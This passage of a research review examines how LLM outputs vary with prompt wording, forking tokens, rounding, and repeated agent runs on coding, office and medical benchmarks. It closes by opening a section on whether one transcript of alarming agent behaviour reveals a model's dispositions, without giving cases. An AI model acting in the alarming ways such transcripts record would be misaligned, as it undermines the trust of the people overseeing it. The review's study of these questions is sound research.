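Liu and Chu also found that, in Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and then by synonyms. A typo often splits a word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym usually replaces one common word with another. A person reading for meaning would probably notice the synonym more than the typo.

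### Newer models and a test that would separate the effects

Larger and newer models aren't consistently less sensitive. Salinas and Morstatter found that the larger Llama 2 models changed fewer answers, but Su and colleagues found a wider spread in scores on common-sense questions for Llama-3.1-70B (40 points) than for Llama-3.1-8B (29 points). GPT-4.1-mini's average score on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of about half a point across Hua and colleagues' templates, but individual answers still varied with the wording in Faghih and colleagues' 2026 tests. None of the formatting experiments described here tested the strongest closed models of late 2026, so those models' sensitivity to separators and spaces is unknown.

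A score combines all three effects. If a share $v$ of the replies contains a real answer, a share $c$ of those answers is right, and the scorer recognises a share $r$ of the right ones, then the score is

$$S = v \times c \times r$$

as long as the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. Misunderstood instructions lower $v$, changes in content affect $c$, and misreading lowers $r$.

Researchers can't just discard the failed replies and compare $c$ between formats. With the original instruction, about 56% of Qwen3-8B's replies contained a real answer, and about 40% of those were right. With the worked example, nearly all replies contained an answer, but only 34% were right. The model hadn't become worse at mathematics, because the lower figure includes questions it had previously failed to answer. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 40%, it got about 26% of the previously failed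 questions right, which suggests that those questions were mostly harder.

A better experiment would ask the same questions in every format and give the model enough tokens to finish. Researchers would score each reply with both the usual program and human raters who don't know which format produced it. If the raters find a correct answer that the program missed, the error is in the scoring. They would then add one trivial worked example to every format. If the model then answers questions it hadn't answered before, it had misinterpreted the instructions.

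Any remaining differences would be changes in content, but some would occur even if the format stayed the same. The experiment therefore also needs reruns of each unchanged prompt, or a deterministic server. Sampling several replies per question would show how much a format changed the chance of a right answer.

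## How often does one token decide the final answer?

Sampling many replies to a prompt shows how likely each answer is, but not which part of a reply determined its answer. To find out, researchers cut a finished reply at different points, have the model write the rest many times from each point, and compare the final answers. They are looking for forking tokens, which are tokens that greatly change the probabilities of the final answers when replaced with another likely token.

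### Resampling from every position

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a systematic way to find them:

1. The model answers a question by greedy decoding. This reply is the base text.
2. At each position, a program lists up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each listed token, the model writes 30 continuations of the base text up to that position plus the token.
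4. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.

Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when token $w$ stands at position $t$. The outcome distribution at that position is the average over the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

In one of the paper's illustrations, the question is who the British head of state is. Suppose the model has written "The current year is" and the next token has a 60% chance of being 2021 and a 40% chance of being 2024. After 2021, 90% of continuations end with Queen Elizabeth, and after 2024 only 10% do. Before that token is chosen, the chance of ending with the Queen is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$. If the base text continues with 2021, that one token raises the chance to 90%, an increase of 32 percentage points.

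With two candidates, A and B, where the base text contains A, the change is

$$o_{t+1} - o_t = (1 - p_A)\,(o_{t,A} - o_{t,B})$$

Choosing a token that had a 99% probability can't shift the outcome distribution by more than one percentage point. A large jump in that distribution therefore requires a fairly likely alternative token that leads to different answers.

Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each $o_t$ was from the distribution at the start of the text, then used a statistical model to look for sudden breaks, called change points. They counted a text as having a change point if, under the model, at least one was more than nine times as probable as none.

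### What the method found in GPT-3.5

The team analysed 30 texts from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per text:

| Task | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| School mathematics | 27% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
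| Stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |

On average, one token decides the final answer about 29% of the time. Some of these cases are less surprising because the deciding token states the answer. In the last-letter task, for example, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer itself.

Other forks came much earlier. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the base text named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer. By the last token the model's confidence in that answer was almost 100%.

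A few forks occurred at tokens that seem to carry no meaning. In a school math problem, the phrase "weekly consumption" could continue with an opening parenthesis or with "by". The parenthesis only introduced an optional remark, but the most likely final answer was $3,528 after it and $504 after "by". Both answers were wrong. The paper also lists space characters among its unexpected forking tokens.

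Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point, and many of the clearest change points had high probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which rules out large jumps at very probable tokens. The statistical model may have placed some change points one token late, such as on the second half of a name, which is nearly certain once the first half is there.

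A second measure is the estimated chance that a sampled run would get through the whole base text without drawing a token that greatly changed the outcome. The average was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task. This measure is also hard to interpret, because the average was 20% even for the coin task, where the outcome rarely changed. Noise from using only 30 continuations per token may partly explain that low figure.

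### Separating forks from sampling noise

If an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the estimated share will rise and fall along the text even if the true share is constant. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the movement was noise. An AI agent, Silico, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

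The study tested two models with eight billion parameters on 100 general-knowledge questions. It sampled 200 continuations for each likely token or sentence, and 1,000 for two of the questions. With 1,000 continuations, the outcome distribution changed smoothly along most of the text and jumped at only a few points. The difference between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, as expected if the difference came entirely from sampling. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the answer, and the constant small movements in the earlier results were largely an artefact of small samples.

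Some real forks remained, and the tests on large forks covered 35 questions with a shift of more than 15 points between neighbouring positions and 21 with a shift of more than 20. This suggests that between a fifth and a third of the questions had a clear fork, which is close to the 2024 average, though the definitions differ.

*Forking Fast* also reduces the computation needed to find forks. A program locates the jumps, then averages the results from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every token, this was as accurate overall as using about 220 without averaging. Averaging didn't help at the largest forks, where neighbouring positions differ. When the tested positions were 16 tokens apart instead of 4, the error near forks more than doubled, because the program could no longer locate the jump precisely.

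### Testing whole sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, and a step in an argument usually takes at least a sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) therefore looked for decisive sentences rather than single tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong reply to each. The replies averaged 144 sentences. They generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence.

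Removing a sentence and letting the model continue can underestimate how much the sentence's idea matters, because the model often restates the idea in other words. Suppose a sentence gives the model an 80% chance of success, while a sentence with a different meaning would give it 20%. If the model restates the original idea 90% of the time, its success rate after the removal is $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$. The measured drop is only 6 percentage points, although changing the idea would lower the success rate by 60.

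Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose new sentence, $T$, differed in meaning from the original, $S$. They defined the importance of $S$ as the KL divergence between the final answers in the two cases:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

Two sentences counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences. This filter can treat sentences with opposite meanings as the same. It can also leave very few continuations, and in the example above only about 10 of the 100 would remain.

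Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and its chance of success fell over several sentences. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits instead of 20 because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 would have hidden that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

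The ten problems were chosen for their uncertain outcomes, so they can't show how common such sentences are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate from 180 mathematics problems, with 50 continuations at each step. The paper calls a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance of reaching the reply's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps were consequential without thinking mode, and a smaller share were with it. But because replies have many steps, nearly all replies to the hardest problems contained at least one consequential step.

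In 48% to 56% of the replies that models without thinking mode ended with a wrong answer, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in that answer's probability. In thinking mode, this happened in 24% of such replies, and a gradual rise was more common.

It is hard to tell how important a step is from its wording. In one reply, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of reaching its final answer rose from 52% to 94%. Du, Hoyle and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone, and the models did only a little better than chance.

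### Prompts that produce both true and false answers

A model's answers to the same factual question can diverge at the first token. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. It kept the 27 prompts that produced at least two correct completions and two hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to the correct answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 completions and to a wrong one, such as Yangon, in 17. Of the 14 prompts with a false premise, such as one that places the Amazon in Europe, 13 produced both kinds of completion.

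Correct and hallucinated runs start from the same prompt, so they are identical until the first token is generated. After that token, their predictions for the next one differed sharply in 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed in this way. In the other two, both arithmetic problems, the split came one token later. This result is less remarkable than it seems, because different first tokens lead to different predictions whether or not they affect the truth of the completion. In the Myanmar prompt, the first token also begins the name of the city, so it already gives the answer.

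Akarlar then tried to switch runs between correct and hallucinated by copying the hidden state at one layer from a run of one kind into a run of the other. At the most effective layers, this turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations but corrected only 33.3% of hallucinated runs. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16%. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easy to trigger and hard to correct.

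The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Each rate comes from 24 trials, and the highest of 28 rates is probably partly luck. The layer that scored 87.5% scored only 58% to 67% in another part of the study. An ordinary rerun of these prompts was correct only 10.4% of the time, so wrong answers were the normal result. Akarlar doesn't report how often correct runs turn into hallucinations without a copied state, so the copying may have caused fewer hallucinations than the figures suggest.

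### Continuing compared with starting again

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that experiments with continuations should also measure how well the model does when it starts again with the same total number of tokens. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation may add only 1,000. Continuations from token 2,000 can finish, but those from token 1,000 are cut off before the answer. The success rate jumps between the two points even if the model wrote nothing decisive in between.

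Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems, which makes 178 combinations of model and problem. The experiment cut one reply per combination at points from token 16 to token 8,192 and generated four continuations from each, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning. It also ran four fresh attempts at each of several budgets up to 8,192 tokens. If $\hat{p}(t)$ is the success rate after continuing from token $t$, and $\hat{R}(C)$ is the success rate of fresh attempts with $C$ tokens, the value of the text so far is

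$$\text{advantage}(t) = \hat{p}(t) - \hat{R}(t + 1024)$$

Bulut looked for replies in which continuing succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat restarting by at least 50 percentage points, on problems that fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens didn't reliably solve. Only 1 of the 178 combinations qualified. A fairer count is 1 in 94, excluding the 84 combinations in which neither continuing nor restarting reliably solved the problem.

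In all nine cases where Ministral-3 had written a long partial solution and the budgets matched exactly, continuing from it still beat restarting, by a median of 31 points. But in most such cases, a fresh attempt with a larger budget also reached a 75% success rate, so the partial solution mostly saved tokens.

Decisive tokens can exist even though irreplaceable text is rare, because a token can decide the result of one run without deciding whether the model can solve the problem. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 15% of the time. This is a strong fork, with a difference of 75 percentage points between the branches. But a fresh attempt succeeds $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 60\%$ of the time, so the better branch is only 30 points better than starting again and wouldn't meet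 Bulut's standard. After a run takes the worse branch, three fresh attempts would include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time.

Bulut's method also doesn't count forks into error, such as the one at Mia Sara, because it looks only for points where success becomes likely. It will miss many forks towards success too. If fresh attempts succeed 20% of the time, at most 27% of them can reach a point where success is 75% likely, since $0.27 \times 0.75 \approx 0.20$. The experiment examined only one reply per combination. The 1 in 178 figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a token changes the result, though it is good evidence that these models rarely depend on a lucky passage they couldn't find again.

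Bulut also examined whether the first few tokens of a long solution reveal if it will succeed. He trained a simple classifier on a reasoning model's hidden states at token 4 to rank successful attempts above failed ones. It ranked a success above a failure about 85% of the time across different problems, but only 49.6% of the time among attempts at the same problem, which is about chance. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise hard problems. The first token may settle a short factual answer, but the points where a long solution can go right or wrong usually come later.

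### When a rounding error changes the answer

A rounding error can change which token a model chooses only when two tokens are nearly tied. Even then, the error directly changes the model's chance of reaching a particular result only if the token is a forking token, because at other tokens both choices lead to each result about equally often.

Many tokens are nearly tied with an alternative or affect the final answer, but not both. "Queens" and "New York City" were nearly tied in the Feynman text, but both gave the same birthplace. In a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues analysed, the answer depended on whether the next digit was 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). The gap between their logits is $\ln(0.54/0.29) \approx 0.62$, or about ten BF16 steps for logits between 8 and 16. Rounding would almost never put the 8 ahead, although random sampling at temperature 1 would pick it in 29%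 of runs.

In mathematics, the two conditions probably coincide more often than they would by chance. In Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, digits were eight times as common among the tokens that changed as among all tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) tests a method that branches where a model has low confidence, but it doesn't measure whether the outcome changes at those points. On competition problems, the most common branching tokens were digits, variables and symbols such as the equals sign, and 83% of the branching points fell in or just after a key step.

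A rounding error can also change an individual result indirectly. Suppose that after a near tie, token A leads to success with probability $a$ and token B with probability $b$. If the two runs then proceed independently, their results differ with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

When both probabilities are 50%, the token isn't a fork and the average score doesn't change, but the two runs still get different results half the time. After the first split, the runs have different text, which can reverse a later choice that rounding alone could not.

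This indirect route is probably the more common one. In tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, changing the batch size in BF16 altered about 1% of token choices. If an answer has one forking token, and that token is no more likely to change than the others, direct changes to it would alter at most about 1% of results. Hu and Tang saw up to 9.8% of school mathematics results flip between runs. The two studies used different models and servers, and an answer may have several forking tokens, but the gap between 1% and 9.8% is large.

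A split is also less likely to change the result when the answer is already settled. Du and colleagues found that 82% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to school mathematics problems diverged and 19% of its results flipped. The model solved only about a quarter of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B, with its standard chat wrapper, solved 66%, and only 2% of its results flipped.

Training can make near ties less common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised small gaps between the top two logits, which reduced token changes from batching by 35% and the number of texts that diverged by 29%. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and the largest rounding errors could still reverse gaps as wide as before.

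## Do repeated runs of an agent drift apart or end in the same place?

When a model answers a question, it reads only its own text after the prompt, but an agent also reads text from outside. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to search some files, and a program called a scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next call. Changing one word in a command can bring back a different file, so that the model works with different facts from then on, whereas changing a word in a chat reply may only rephrase it.

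The environment can also reduce differences between runs. Two agents that search for a bug in different ways may open the same faulty function, and two different patches may fail the same test. Whether repeated runs drift apart therefore depends on the environment as well as the model.

### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the largest study of this question, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026). They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in real software projects, with automated tests that check whether an agent has resolved each one. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

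The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between the ten runs in brackets:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature (0.2 to 1.0) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
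| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Someone who ran Qwen3-32B once with R2E-Gym at temperature 0 could have reported any score from 19.8% to 25.2%. These ranges are about what the standard deviations imply, since ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations.

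Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and it increased the spread for four of them. Runs at temperature 0 can still differ because of rounding, batching and variation in tool responses. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

The spread also gives a rough estimate of the flip rate, $f$. Over $n$ tasks, the scores of two runs typically differ by $\sqrt{f/n}$, as in the mathematics reruns, and also by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, so

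$$f \approx 2n\sigma^2$$

With 500 tasks and the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives an estimate that about 22% of tasks change between solved and unsolved from one run to the next. Direct counts support an estimate of this size. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so 37% of tasks had mixed results. At temperature 0, the formula gives estimates of roughly 10% to 32% of tasks changing between runs.

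Bjarnason and colleagues also recorded where pairs of runs first split. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32. In both cases, almost the whole run comes after the split. If nearly every pair of runs splits this early and most tasks still give the same result, an early split does little to predict which results will change.

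### "Search" and "check"

Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 show how an early split might matter. The task was to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over its Paginator, which divides long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, but at token 94, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check".

In the "search" run, the agent then guessed a file path and looked only in that file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, and the run failed. In the "check" run, the agent searched a whole folder, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

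Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. The order of events is consistent with that account, but two runs can't show that "search" made failure more likely. The narrower search still found the right file, and the run failed because of a later mistake that a run beginning with "check" could also have made. Resampling from each word, as in the study of forking tokens by Bigelow and colleagues, would show whether the word mattered. If 60 of 100 new runs succeeded after "check" and only 20 of 100 after "search", the word would be a forking token. If about 40 succeeded after each, the result would depend on later choices.

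### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times to run two agents in order to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between their scores:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per agent, and each run covers the whole test. The usual 5% limit on false alarms gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes

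$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 8.8$$

or 9 runs per agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36 runs. For two agents and 500 tasks, that is 36,000 attempts. With the smallest standard deviation in the study, 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough to detect 1 point, and with the largest, 1.8 points, it would take 51.

The calculation covers only the noise from rerunning these 500 tasks, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The formula also assumes that the standard deviation is already known. If it is 0.7, one run is enough by the formula to detect a difference of 5 points, but you can't estimate the standard deviation from one run.

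Single runs can also rank agents in the wrong order. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares four models, and drawing one run per question changed their ranking 29.3% of the time. The two weakest models were only 1.5 points apart, so some reversals were to be expected.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more as tasks get longer, because an early difference can affect more of the later steps. They did not test this by comparing short runs with long ones. Their scaffolds also kept the full history in the model's context, whereas many commercial agents summarise it during long tasks.

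### The same tools with different details

If runs usually differ only in wording, longer tasks will not necessarily vary more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls agents made in repeated runs. The experiment used ten simulated tools, including a calendar and an email search, that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, giving 1,140 runs.

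Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly. The order of tool calls was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments the model passed to the tools, such as names, dates and search terms, scored 0.69. That score overstates the disagreement because it treats "Alice" and "alice" as different even when the tool ignores capitalization, and it usually gives zero to a step where two runs call different tools.

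The consistency of the tool order across runs was also related to success. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task in half by how similar their tool sequences were. The more consistent half gave correct results 90.2% of the time and the other half 61.2%, while the similarity of the arguments didn't predict success. Variation in tool order may not cause the failures, because a hard or vague task could cause both.

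In 60% of cases, the runs first differed within the first two steps. But even the tasks classed as hard took only about three tool calls on average, so two steps were most of the run. Tasks this short can't show whether agents drift apart over time.

### Different orders for the same patient

Different arguments often have the same effect in office tasks, but they may not in medicine. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read patients' records and submit orders for tests, medicines and referrals. Two small models attempted 50 tasks five times each, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. The team compared the orders separately from the benchmark's result for each run.

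At 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B submitted an order in at least one run of 43 tasks. In all 43, the orders differed somewhere among the five runs:

- In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none.
- In 28 tasks, the runs that placed orders disagreed on their medical content, such as a test code, a recorded value or a dose.
- In 12 tasks, the runs sent orders to different addresses on the record server.

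The verdict stayed the same in 22 of the 43 tasks, so the actions changed more often than the score. In almost all of those 22 tasks, the agent failed every run, but in different ways. No agent passed all five runs of a task while placing medically different orders.

The figure of 43 out of 43 also depends on the number of runs, because the chance of at least one difference rises with every extra run. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report how often two runs of the same task disagree. For Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 78% at the higher temperature and 33% at the lower one. For Qwen3-4B it was 29% and 8%.

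### Where results stay the same

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents items such as temporary download links, which they must use before a deadline and without changing a character. A simulated clock and fixed random seeds keep the environment the same in every run. At temperature 0, 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task gave the same pass-or-fail result in all three runs. In the other 13.4%, one run differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. Two runs of the same model on the same task therefore disagreed about 9% of the time.

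Some of this stability comes from weak models. Several scored 0%, and a model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The test also compares only results, so agents may have taken different actions that it didn't detect.

By the paper's counts, eight of the 33 tasks account for 43 of about 98 inconsistent combinations, slightly less than half, although the paper describes this as most of the variation. Those eight average five or six inconsistent combinations each, compared with about two for each of the other tasks. Many of the eight depend on timing. One requires the agent to keep renewing an access token without exceeding a limit on requests. A small delay can make such a task impossible to finish but would have no effect on most other tasks.

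*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three Polish-language models on tasks with weather tools, at temperature 0. Some tasks came in pairs with the same prompt, tools and step limit but different scoring rules, so each pair worked as a rerun. Of 180 pairs, 100 had identical complete outputs, 43 differed from the first step, and 37 diverged later.

For the largest model, Bielik-11B, 15 of 60 pairs diverged. In five of those 15, one run passed and the other failed for reasons unrelated to the difference in scoring. The sample is small, but it suggests that when two runs of an agent diverge, they often still reach the same result but sometimes don't.

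These splits may not have been random. When Prejzner repeated 80 runs from another part of the study, all of them gave exactly the same results as before, even with different graphics software. Prejzner suggests that the output may depend on a prompt's position in the sequence of tests. Reusing cached computations could cause this, though the study doesn't test it.

Random sampling caused a much larger difference. At temperature 0.7, Bielik-11B solved 8, 49 and 48 of 67 tasks with three different seeds. If each task had succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation would have been about four tasks at most, so luck on individual tasks can't explain the score of 8. In that run, malformed tool calls led to more malformed calls in later steps. The program also restarted the random number generator with the same seed at every step, which may have made the mistake more likely to recur,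 though Prejzner doesn't think this explains the collapse by itself. The formula for the number of runs would be a poor guide for an agent like this, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

### A model of leaving and returning

None of these studies recorded the state of the environment after every step, so they can't show whether runs that separate meet again. A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose two runs begin on a shared course. At each step they have a chance $a$ of separating, and if they are separated they have a chance $r$ of returning to the same state. The chance that they are apart after $t$ steps is

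$$s_t = \frac{a}{a+r}\left[1 - (1-a-r)^t\right]$$

With a 5% chance of separating at each step, the results are:

| Steps | No return | 5% chance of return | 20% chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 20% |

If two runs have a 5% chance of separating at each step and never come back together, the chance that they are apart keeps rising towards 100%. If separated runs also have a 20% chance of coming back together at each step, the chance that they are apart levels off at $0.05/(0.05+0.20) = 20\%$, and making the task longer hardly changes it.

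By step 50, 92% of pairs have separated at least once, whatever the chance of return. Their transcripts remain different even if the two runs later return to the same state, so in the last column 92% of pairs have different text but only 20% are in different states. A researcher who compared only the text would conclude that nearly all the runs had drifted apart.

Some mistakes are permanent, since an agent can't unsend an email or use an expired link. Suppose that at each step, separated runs have a 20% chance of rejoining and a 1% chance of becoming permanently separated. Then about 9% of pairs are permanently apart after 50 steps and 62% after 500. Long tasks could therefore vary more, as Bjarnason and colleagues expect, even if agents recover from most detours.

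The model is too simple because it ignores the agent's history, which the agent reads before every step. Two runs that return to the same state still have different histories. A failed attempt in one run might lead the agent to avoid a method that it tries in the other, so runs that have separated once may be more likely to separate again.

### What brings runs back together

The task itself often leads runs to the same place. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows eight runs of a simulated household task, putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. Seven runs searched the countertop and then the dresser, and one went to the toilet instead of the dresser. After finding a bottle, all eight took it to the cabinet, opened the door and put it inside, which completed the task, though they may not all have used the same bottle. The paper uses this example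 to illustrate different routes, so it doesn't show how often runs end in the same place after taking different routes.

In programming, test results and error messages can have the same effect. Suppose one agent writes a loop with an error and another writes it correctly. If a test reports the line that failed, the first agent can fix it, and both programs then pass. The transcripts still differ, and the code may too, but the programs do the same thing.

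Feedback helps only if the agent responds to it. In ContractBench, the Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters stopped after one or two failed attempts and completed no tasks. The nine-billion-parameter version tried other commands and waited when the server was unavailable, and it succeeded 56.6% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It solved 8 when told the type of error it had made, 6 with no hint and 5 with a misleading hint. These counts differ by only a few runs, so they are weak evidence that describing an error helps.

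The scaffold, the software surrounding the model, can also correct a mistake. One of Prejzner's models repeatedly put the tool's name in the wrong field of its tool call and failed all six tasks of one type. When the scaffold rewrote the faulty calls automatically, the model passed five of the six.

The medical benchmark removes this kind of feedback. It never sends an agent's orders to the record server, and it reports success for any order in a readable format. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses that the agents had used. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other with an error message. The benchmark would have reported success for both, so an agent that used the wrong address had no reason to try again. If agents had received the server's actual replies, they might have corrected the address in some of these runs.

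### Signs that some runs don't return

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, found that many runs are heading for success or failure well before they end. They chose tasks that a model solved only some of the time and ran each about 50 times. They converted every action and environment response into an embedding and trained a program to predict whether the run would succeed, letting it wait when unsure.

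At a confidence threshold of 90%, the program made early predictions for 45% of runs on a customer-service test, and 84% of those predictions were right. On a test of tool calls, it made early predictions for 37% of runs and was right 90% of the time. Later steps therefore seldom reversed the course of these runs. On a test of medical diagnosis, early predictions were little better than chance, either because the result was still open or because the embeddings missed the relevant details. Gill and colleagues left out tasks that a model always solves or always fails, so the figures don't apply to those.

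Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure disagreement between actions directly. They compare two runs turn by turn and assign each pair of actions a distance $d$. It is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The total is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

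where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two actions at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later turns less weight.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.672 on the ToolSandbox test and 0.873 on an airline-service test. Abichandani and colleagues attribute the higher score to small early differences that grow over many turns. But a single total can't show whether differences grew, because runs that disagree from the first turn could score the same as runs that slowly drift apart. Comparing runs turn by turn also creates false disagreements. If one agent asks an extra question, all its later actions come a turn late and count as different, even if both agents finish the same job.

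Training Qwen2.5-7B to reduce disagreement between repeated runs did not make it more successful. Its disagreement score on ToolSandbox fell from 0.672 to 0.317, but the number of runs that completed the task also fell, from 19 to 16 out of 64.

### How to tell drift from return

To find out whether an agent's runs drift apart or end in the same place, researchers would save a copy of the environment after every step of many runs and compare the copies, ignoring details such as timestamps. For a programming task, they could compare the files and the tests that pass, and for an office task, the calendar entries and sent messages. If the share of pairs of runs in different states keeps rising with the number of steps, the runs are drifting apart. If it levels off, pairs are returning to the same state about as often as they leave it.

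Runs can reach the same state at different times, so comparing them by step number would miss some cases where they end up in the same place. *STAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, instead groups steps from different runs when the environment is in the same state. It requires an exact match for structured data and a close match for free text. The same grouping could show where runs that drifted apart return to a shared state.

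Testing whether runs stay apart or come back together would require long tasks. In the two-state model, 23% of pairs are apart after five steps if runs never return, and 15% are apart if they have a 20% chance of returning at each step. Even 100 independent pairs of each kind wouldn't be enough to reliably detect that difference. After 50 steps, the figures are 92% and 20%, and ten pairs of each kind would usually be enough.

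Saved copies would also let researchers resample from each side of a split. To test whether feedback brings runs back together, they could repeat the experiment with error messages hidden and check whether more runs stay apart.

A fair test of how task length affects variation between runs would compare short and long tasks that the agent solves about equally often, because results vary most when the agent has an even chance of success. If it has a 90% chance of solving each short task and a 50% chance of solving each long one, the variance of a single result rises from 0.09 to 0.25, even if length only makes the task harder.

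## What one transcript can show about a model's dispositions

Long agent runs are slow and expensive to repeat, so the evidence of alarming behaviour is often a single transcript. Sceptics argue that it shows little about the model's character, because it is one draw from a distribution and the next run might have gone differently. Others reply that it proves the behaviour is possible, and that one case can be strong evidence when a well-behaved model would almost never act that way.

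### What one run can establish

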